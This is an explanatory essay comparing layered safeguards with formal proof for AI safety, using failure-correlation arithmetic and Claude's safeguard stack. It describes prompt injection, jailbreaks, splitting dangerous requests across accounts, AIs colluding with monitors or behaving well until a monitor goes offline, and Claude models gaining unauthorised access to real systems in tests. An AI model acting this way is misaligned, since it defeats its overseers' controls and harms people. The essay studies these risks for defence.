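# Layered safeguards or mathematical guarantees: two approaches to preventing AI catastrophe

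## Layered protection and mathematical proof: the basic ideas

Defence in depth and formal verification are two ways to try to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from causing a catastrophe. Defence in depth uses several safeguards, or layers, so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. AI developers stack safeguards because each technique has limits, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of a series of expert reviews that governments initiated in 2023. A smaller group of researchers wants advanced AI systems to act only under a mathematical guarantee.

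A model that knows enough biology could help someone make a pathogen. A developer who relies on layers trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters both incoming questions and outgoing answers, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. Outside the company, firms that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). Other layers have to catch the remaining 2%, as well as refused requests that a determined person rephrases until the model answers. Models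 trained directly on DNA or protein sequences cannot refuse requests because they do not represent a user's intent. For these models, protection depends mostly on external controls, above all on who gets access, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

A proof requirement would obstruct the same person in a different way. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose DNA synthesis machines that operate only when given a proof of safety. A checker inside the machine receives the sequence with a proof that it meets a written safety requirement, and starts the synthesis only if every step of the proof is valid, so nobody has to guess whether the customer is lying. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which introduced the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI), sketch a quantitative version in which an AI system verifies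 that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Both versions need a mathematical account of how a molecule's structure relates to disease.

### Defence in depth

The phrase "defense in depth" comes from the First World War. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* how the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through the front. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and, as a last resort, a device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

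In a 1957 report, the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in Drouin, 2016, *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*). The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied the term "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. The term remained in use, but *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that people have not always used or defined it consistently.

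The most orderly statement is probably the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has five levels:

1. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems detect and correct abnormal operation when it happens anyway.
3. Engineered safety features control the accidents that the designers foresaw.
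4. Accident management limits the severe accidents that they did not design for.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from a release of radioactivity.

The advisory group treats the independence of these levels as a key element, and Drouin illustrates this with pumps. Two pumps are safer than one, safer still with separate pipes in separate compartments, and even safer if one runs on a motor and the other on steam. Engineers fear a common cause, a single condition that makes several layers fail at once. A fire or an earthquake, for example, can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Layers that tend to fail in the same situations show correlated failure, and the protection they provide together depends heavily on how correlated their failures are.

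Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI, using the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce the risk substantially, though none is perfect. Some of the layers they consider don't involve the AI model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

### The Swiss-cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model of accidents, developed by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied everyday slips before turning to industrial disasters. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a pub napkin and Reason added the holes. The planes stood for the parts of any productive organisation, from senior managers down to technical defences. Reason published the first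 versions in his 1990 book *Human Error*. The round holes in one of those drawings gave Rob Lee, then head of the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra, the idea of comparing the planes to Swiss cheese, which he proposed in the early 1990s.

Reason kept revising the model during the 1990s. In 1993 he added a direct path from managers' decisions to the defences, because accident reports, including those on the space shuttle Challenger, had persuaded him that a catastrophe can happen without any error by a front-line worker. In 1997 he simplified the model to hazards, defences and losses. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, then brought the image of the cheese slices to a wide audience.

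Each slice is a layer of protection, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon or a written procedure. The holes are weaknesses, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard pass through them all.

Reason names two sources of holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers. Some of those decisions are sensible, and the conditions they create can lie dormant for years. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for prevention because people can find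 and fix them before an accident, while the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. In an AI company, an engineer who turns off a filter to fix an outage commits an active failure. A decision a year earlier to train two filters on the same examples creates a latent condition, since both filters may have the same hole.

In the Swiss cheese model, the holes line up by chance. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on patient safety, the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital better than it suits an AI filter facing an adaptive attacker, a person or AI system that searches for holes that line up and changes its attempts as it learns. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also objected that the model assumes independent barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, answering that critics have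 focused on the simplified 2000 drawing and neglected the richer versions before it.

### Formal verification

Software engineers usually check a program by running it on examples. Formal verification analyzes the program's text instead. For example, a program might fill an array, a row of *n* memory slots numbered 0 to *n* − 1, with zeros. Writing to a slot number outside that range would damage memory that belongs to something else, a common cause of crashes and security holes.

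```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

Every write must go to a slot *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The proof is by induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start, and that if it is true at one stage, it is also true at the next. Here the statement is that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* whenever the program reaches the test "i < n".

On the first arrival *i* is 0, and *n* cannot be negative, so the statement is true. Now suppose it is true on some arrival. If *i* equals *n*, the loop stops and writes nothing more. If *i* is smaller than *n*, the program writes to slot *i*, which lies inside the array, and then the counter goes up by one. Since *i* was a whole number below *n*, its new value is at most *n*, so the statement is also true on the next arrival. It is therefore true on every arrival, and the program never writes outside the array. This proof holds for arrays of any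 length and doesn't require running the program.

A reader can check a four-line proof by eye, but proofs about real software are far longer, and people make mistakes in them. Verification engineers therefore write them in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step automatically. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro base their whole proposal on this difference, because an AI system can supply the proof, and no system, however intelligent, can prove something false.

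Suppose that, instead of proving the program correct, a tester runs it on a thousand arrays of up to 100 slots and sees no error. Suppose also that the programmer has stored the counter in eight bits, which hold only the numbers from −128 to 127. On an array of 200 slots, the counter climbs to 127, the next addition wraps it round to −128, and the program writes outside the array. None of the thousand tests could have shown this, because their arrays were too small. A verifier that models eight-bit arithmetic would find the fault, because the step from *i* to *i* + 1 fails when *i* is 127. A verifier that treats the counter as an ordinary whole number would miss the fault and accept the proof above, which is valid only for a machine whose counter can't overflow.

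Testing does support statistical conclusions. If a system handles a thousand randomly drawn inputs without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only until other drivers learn that they can behave aggressively around it. Attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike the ones tested. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

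Proof can be applied to an AI system's actions without any proof about the AI's own workings. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this to AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email and payments. Each action an agent requests must come with a proof, written in Lean, that the action complies with an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

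In the running example used by Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to one consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. An email then tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock cannot detect the trick, but it blocks the action because no valid proof exists that the address is on the approved list. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold for every agent, even a malicious one. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's own software and the descriptions of what each tool does.

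*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a related design. The agent writes its intended action in a fixed format, and an automatic solver looks for a way to satisfy the action and the safety rules together. If it finds one, the action is consistent with the rules in the current state. Unless the format leaves no detail unspecified, this is weaker than proving that the action follows the rules in every case the model allows.

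### From properties to reality

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) sets out four levels that make it easier to see what a proof connects and what it leaves unconnected. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library with about a million users that tests programs on randomly generated inputs.

| Level | Meaning | Array program | Travel contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | What should always, or never, be true | The program never damages other data | The family sleeps in decent hotels |
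| Specification | An exact description of what the system does | Every write has 0 ≤ *i* < *n* | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 |
| Implementation | The thing that does it | The four lines of code | The Airlock and its tools |
| Reality | What happens in the world | The contents of the memory chip | The actual room |

Hatfield-Dodds considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. Two gaps matter most for AI. The specification-implementation gap is the difference between what people specified and what the system does. The world-specification gap is the difference between what people specified or modelled and what matters in reality. A proof about the implementation can close the first gap but not the second.

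The hotel clause shows both. The rating comes from an AI model with a fixed prompt, which the two parties choose at signing, and the contract treats that rating as true. The proof ensures that the agent books no hotel with a recorded rating below 7, but the room may still be dreadful. The eight-bit counter is another example if the verifier assumed ordinary whole numbers. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about proofs on neural networks that treat the computer's rounded decimals as exact real numbers. The gap is far wider for DNA. He says that verifying that a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

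### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In loss of control, the system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues class misuse as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction.

Layers of protection against misuse can be added at many points, since someone who wants to release a pathogen also has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. But the filters around a model work only while the developer runs it. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy without the filters. The problem with safeguards against loss of control is that the system may recognise them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means that dangerous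 capabilities could go undetected before release. Refusal training is also little help against a system that has stopped cooperating.

A proof checker looks most attractive as a safeguard against loss of control, because it does not depend on the AI's intentions. It works only if every channel through which the system can affect the world passes through the checker, and if the model behind the proof describes those channels correctly. Misuse is harder to rule out by proof, because much of the harm depends on what a person in a laboratory does with an answer after the system has given it. That person can also use another AI system that has no checker. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their approach can eliminate misuse too, but the claim relies on global standards under which powerful hardware will not run code that lacks a proof of compliance.

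Layered protection is meant to make it unlikely that every safeguard fails at once, while a formal proof shows that a stated property holds whenever the stated premises do. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, favor layers because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when a catastrophe is at stake. They note that even a mathematical guarantee may rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or may apply to a system that performs too poorly for anyone to use. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that guarantees are necessary, but they recommend several layers of protection as well, and would monitor a verified system while it runs for signs that its model of the world is wrong.

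## When imperfect layers add up to safety

The argument for protecting AI systems with layers has three premises:

1. No single method is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Each layer stops a share of the failures or attacks that reach it.
3. Different layers fail in different situations.

If all three are true, a developer can reach a very low risk by stacking methods that are mediocre on their own.

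The first premise has good support. Dung and Mai point out that people still get language models to answer forbidden requests, despite massive efforts to prevent this. Standard safety training has also failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Every method also depends on people who make mistakes and machines that break down, which limits its reliability.

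*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) defends the second premise by objecting to the habit of judging each layer alone. The creators of a laboratory safety test had concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratory use, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a model does not work alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, together they miss 15% instead of 50%, so the assistant helps more when the researcher is tired.

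Both figures assume that the assistant's mistakes are independent of the researcher's. Radpour warns that this stops being true when people defer to the assistant. A researcher who stops looking and trusts the assistant will miss 30% of hazards, more than the 20% they would miss alone.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, as Dung and Mai show with a simple calculation. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that the layers only ever fail together, the probability is 10%, which is a billion times higher even though each layer is just as reliable.

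### Common causes

Real layers fall somewhere in between. A simple model supposes that with probability *c* a common cause disables every layer at once. Otherwise each of the *n* layers fails independently with probability *q*. The probability that they all fail is then

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ*

The first term covers the common cause, and the second covers the cases in which all the layers happen to fail separately. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, and the common cause has a probability of 0.005, or one in 200. Then *q* is about 0.0955.

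| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.41% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% |

Only one in twenty of each layer's failures comes from the common cause, a share that reliability engineers call the beta factor. But with three layers, the common cause accounts for about 85% of the remaining risk, and adding seven more layers barely reduces that risk. Halving the probability of the common cause would lower the risk with three layers to 0.34%, which is less than the risk with ten layers at the original probability.

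For AI, the most obvious common cause of failure across layers is theft of the model's weights, since none of the developer's filters or monitors runs on a stolen copy. Developers can reduce this risk by securing the weights better, but not by adding another filter.

### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without any common cause, simply because some cases are hard for all of them. The reliability theorists Eckhardt and Lee worked out the mathematics for computer programs, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test the same software. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that two layers miss a given case. Both vary from case to case. If the layers have no other connection, the probability that both miss is

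*P*(both miss) = mean of *a* × mean of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive when *a* and *b* tend to be high on the same cases. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to spot and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 55%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Two independent layers would both miss 1% of attacks, but these two both miss 3.25%, because they often miss the same hard cases.

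Further layers keep helping here, since each has an independent chance of catching the hard cases. Three layers together miss 1.7%, and ten miss about 0.025%. A common cause that makes every layer fail at once could produce the same results for two layers (10% each and 3.25% together). Its probability would have to be about 2.7%, and no number of layers could bring the risk below that. A developer who has tested only two layers together can't tell which situation applies, and the two forecasts for ten layers differ by a factor of about a hundred.

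Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program without talking to each other, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

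They also combined the programs in groups of three that decided by majority vote. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, a trio would have averaged less than one failure. Correlation removed most of that expected benefit, but trios still failed about a third as often as single programs. About two thirds of all possible trios never failed.

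### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Developers usually argue that their safeguards are independent by pointing out that they look different. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured independence among safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before those actions take effect. One safeguard used 174 written rules to search an action's text for suspicious patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

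Of 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, two judges from the same company each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a third judge from that company lowered the share missed by all of them only to 4.6%. Pairing one judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

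Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage, so a safeguard's value apparently depended on how it works, not who made it. Improving one layer can also fail to make the whole system safer. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

These results have limits. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area they were not written for, and a layer that weak adds little even if it fails independently of the others. The rules and the judge failed together only seven times, too few for Yang to claim he had shown that they fail independently. Also, nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of six safeguards against attackers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found that it performed worse than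 the safeguards' separate results predicted.

Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that the votes of nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

There is also evidence that the problem gets worse as models improve. Ghanem cites this as a reason not to let one family of models build and check the same software. The finding comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Comparing mistakes is harder than it sounds, because accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues therefore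 subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

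Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a different method. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

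Both teams relied heavily on multiple-choice questions and used models released before mid-2025, so neither result shows directly how today's safeguards behave under attack. Even if models' mistakes become more similar, joint failures may not become more common, because better models make fewer mistakes. For two layers with the same failure rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their failures, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Two layers that each fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 fail together 3.7% of the time. If progress cuts each failure rate to 2% but raises the correlation to 0.7, they fail together 1.4% of the time. The total risk falls, but the second layer now catches less than a third of the first layer's failures, compared with almost two thirds before. A developer who relies on better models will probably become safer, but will gain less and less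 from stacking them.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Filters and judges work around a model. Other layers are supposed to make the model itself want the right things, or at least act as if it did, and nobody can yet measure how often these would fail in a very capable system. Dung and Mai instead asked under which conditions each technique might fail. They considered seven:

- **Cost:** developers will not or cannot pay the safety tax, the extra expense or lost performance that a technique imposes.
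- **Capability jumps:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** models start to feign good behaviour early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard judging:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
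- **Dangerous generalisation:** a model behaves well in training and differently in new situations.

They then judged seven techniques against this list. Their summary table and their discussion disagree in three places, which the last column shows.

| Technique | How it works | Exposed to, according to the summary table | Where the discussion differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, dangerous generalisation | |
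| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system does the rating, guided by written principles | Everything except cost | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Everything except cost | |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, dangerous generalisation; cost unclear | |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Early deception, dangerous generalisation | One passage mentions only early deception |
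| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear | Capability jumps are a failure mode |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, dangerous generalisation | Deception and collusion are possible too |

The three cheapest and most practical training methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven weaknesses. This overlap is unsurprising, because all three fit into the standard way of training language models. Combining them would look like defence in depth but might provide little of it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but both are expensive, and companies racing each other have reasons to avoid the expense.

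Dung and Mai find debate combined with representation engineering the most promising. According to the table, at least one of the two should still work under every condition except dangerous generalisation, which threatens all the techniques but Scientist AI. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits into ordinary training.

Dung and Mai also recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they are less reliable on their own. For example, in Yang's figures, adding a second judge that misses 10.5% of dangerous actions left 5.2% unblocked. An unrelated safeguard would have left 4.2%, even if it missed 40%.

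Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis exploratory. The ratings are their own judgements, neither list is complete, and they left out monitoring and safety evaluations. A mark in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. The mark doesn't show how likely that condition is, or how likely the technique is to fail when the condition holds, so no one can calculate a correlation from the table. The disagreement over iterated amplification matters in practice because, if the discussion is right, only debate and Scientist AI resist a model that learns to deceive early.

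### Accidents in which no layer fails

The calculations so far all start from the failure rate of each layer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is the wrong place to start. They come from systems safety, a field that explains accidents by how the parts of a system interact, including the people and organisations that run it. In their view, the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random, whereas the structure of the system determines where danger arises. An accident can happen even when every component works exactly as specified.

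One of their examples is a program that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Because Black patients in the United States spend far less on treatment for the same conditions, the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, and the program predicted costs as intended, but their choice of measure hid the problem.

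Safeguards around an AI model can fail to prevent harm in a similar way. Suppose someone splits a dangerous project into twenty questions, each of which a student might ask, and spreads them over several accounts. Every filter correctly passes every question. No layer has a hole in the usual sense, because nobody designed any layer to check the questions together.

Kroll and colleagues also distrust multiplying small probabilities. The figures often come from the component's manufacturer and assume proper maintenance, and the tiny result gives a false sense of control. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed.

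This is a strong objection to treating one in ten billion as an estimate of anyone's actual risk, but a weaker one to having several layers. An organisation that adopts Kroll and colleagues' advice on incentives, senior safety staff and honest reporting still needs something to stop a dangerous request. The common-cause term could in principle include some organisational problems, since a company in a hurry may neglect all its layers at once. But nobody knows how large that term should be, and for a company with more than a few layers, it accounts for most of the calculated risk.

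### Attackers who keep trying

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through one attack in a thousand. That is a comfortable figure for accidents and a poor one for an adaptive attacker. If each attempt has a separate 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Sending the same message repeatedly to a filter that always gives the same verdict achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the calculation suggests, and software can make the attempts with little effort.

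A capable AI system could be a more dangerous attacker than a person because it may know how its own safeguards work. It could behave well until a monitor goes offline, or get the AI system that watches it to collude. Since it would be looking for a moment when the holes in several layers line up, the chance of that happening by accident would be a poor measure of the risk. The risk would depend instead on whether the system can find a path through all the layers.

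Defenders of layers can reply that searching takes attempts, and failed attempts leave traces. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker banned or the AI system shut down. The chance of succeeding before being caught, however long the attacker continues, is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.1% and *d* at 5%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 2%, compared with near certainty if nobody is watching. If *d* falls to 1%, the attacker's chance rises to about 9%. A layer that seldom blocks anything can therefore be valuable if it detects the attempts that other layers block.

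The reply has weaknesses. A banned person can open another account. An AI system with a copy of its monitor can practise on it undetected, and one that can work out a way past the layers by reasoning alone needs only one attempt. Layers are probably useful against systems up to some unknown level of ability, because those systems have to experiment and will make visible mistakes.

### A proof that some attack gets through

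*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that it is impossible for a developer to avoid this contest by finding a set of guardrails that no prompt can defeat. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST, the US standards agency where Apostol Vassilev works, announced it in June. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

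The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which is about the length of computer programs. The relevant statement is "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless words. So the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

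Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could verify the statement for even one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, from the shortest upwards, until it finds a prompt with such a proof, and then prints that prompt. The program consists of fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down (20 bits for *n* = 1,000,000). If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that, according to a valid proof, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

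Vassilev concludes that for any fixed, finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will evade them. This doesn't follow from the unprovable statement alone, because that statement concerns the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Nor does being finite make a guardrail evadable, since one that refuses every prompt is finite and no prompt can get past it. The link to real attacks comes from an argument that people can express the same harmful intention in endlessly many ambiguous ways, and that a useful system has to keep answering the innocent requests that resemble them.

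Real models also read only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for this case, but an organisation could in principle check every prompt and list the results. In practice, none has the resources to do so.

The proof therefore shows that an attack exists, but not that attacks are common or easy to find, or that an ordinary user will ever come across one. It doesn't explain how to construct an attack, nor does it rule out every kind of safeguard. The Airlock described earlier refuses any action that lacks a proof, so a true statement that nobody can prove makes it less useful but no less safe.

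The theorem does count against installing guardrails once and leaving them alone. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails to block those found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. In NIST's announcement, he says the aim is for the cost of finding new exploits to exceed attackers' resources. Serious unknown flaws in conventional software have often been so expensive to find that only attackers with the means of a nation state could afford it. Language models are harder to defend because they accept ordinary language as input.

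## What testing shows about layered AI safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both argued for layered safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists defence in depth among its principles and describes stacking interventions so that safety comes from redundancy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. Training should give the model the right goals, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm if training fails.

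Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 on how well layered safeguards work concerns Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have published test results and accounts of what went wrong.

### The layers around Claude

Developers can add the first layer before training by removing dangerous material from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats. Their models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on it, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Someone who steals the model's weights can't simply switch this layer off, as they could with filters and monitors.

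The next safeguard is alignment training, in which Anthropic trains Claude towards a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. In one passage, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The value of most other tests depends on how far training achieves this consistency.

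Classifiers are smaller programs that read requests and answers and intervene when the subject looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how they work in Fable 5, a model for the general public. On some topics, a weaker model answers instead. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledges that they catch some harmless requests. Most of the requests they catch are probably harmless. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in a thousand was malicious, at least 39 of every 40 interruptions would affect innocent users. The next version, Fable 5.1, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for that version.

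Monitoring is meant to catch what gets past the filters. For Claude's use inside the company, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes automated review after an action from measures that can block it, such as code change reviews and sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from other systems). Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined OpenAI's equivalent system for three weeks and found gaps, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review published by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI has since widened the system's coverage.

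Account checks determine who can use a model with weaker filters. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. For these customers, the account check partly replaces the classifiers instead of adding to them, so an impostor who passes it faces weaker safeguards than an anonymous Fable user.

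Securing the model weights protects the layers that exist only on the developer's own computers. The last layer is incident response, which means finding out what went wrong, telling the people affected and fixing the cause. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

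Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for these incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model runs, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Using Claude to review Claude's conduct leaves room for correlated failure, since the reviewer may excuse the same behavior as the original model.

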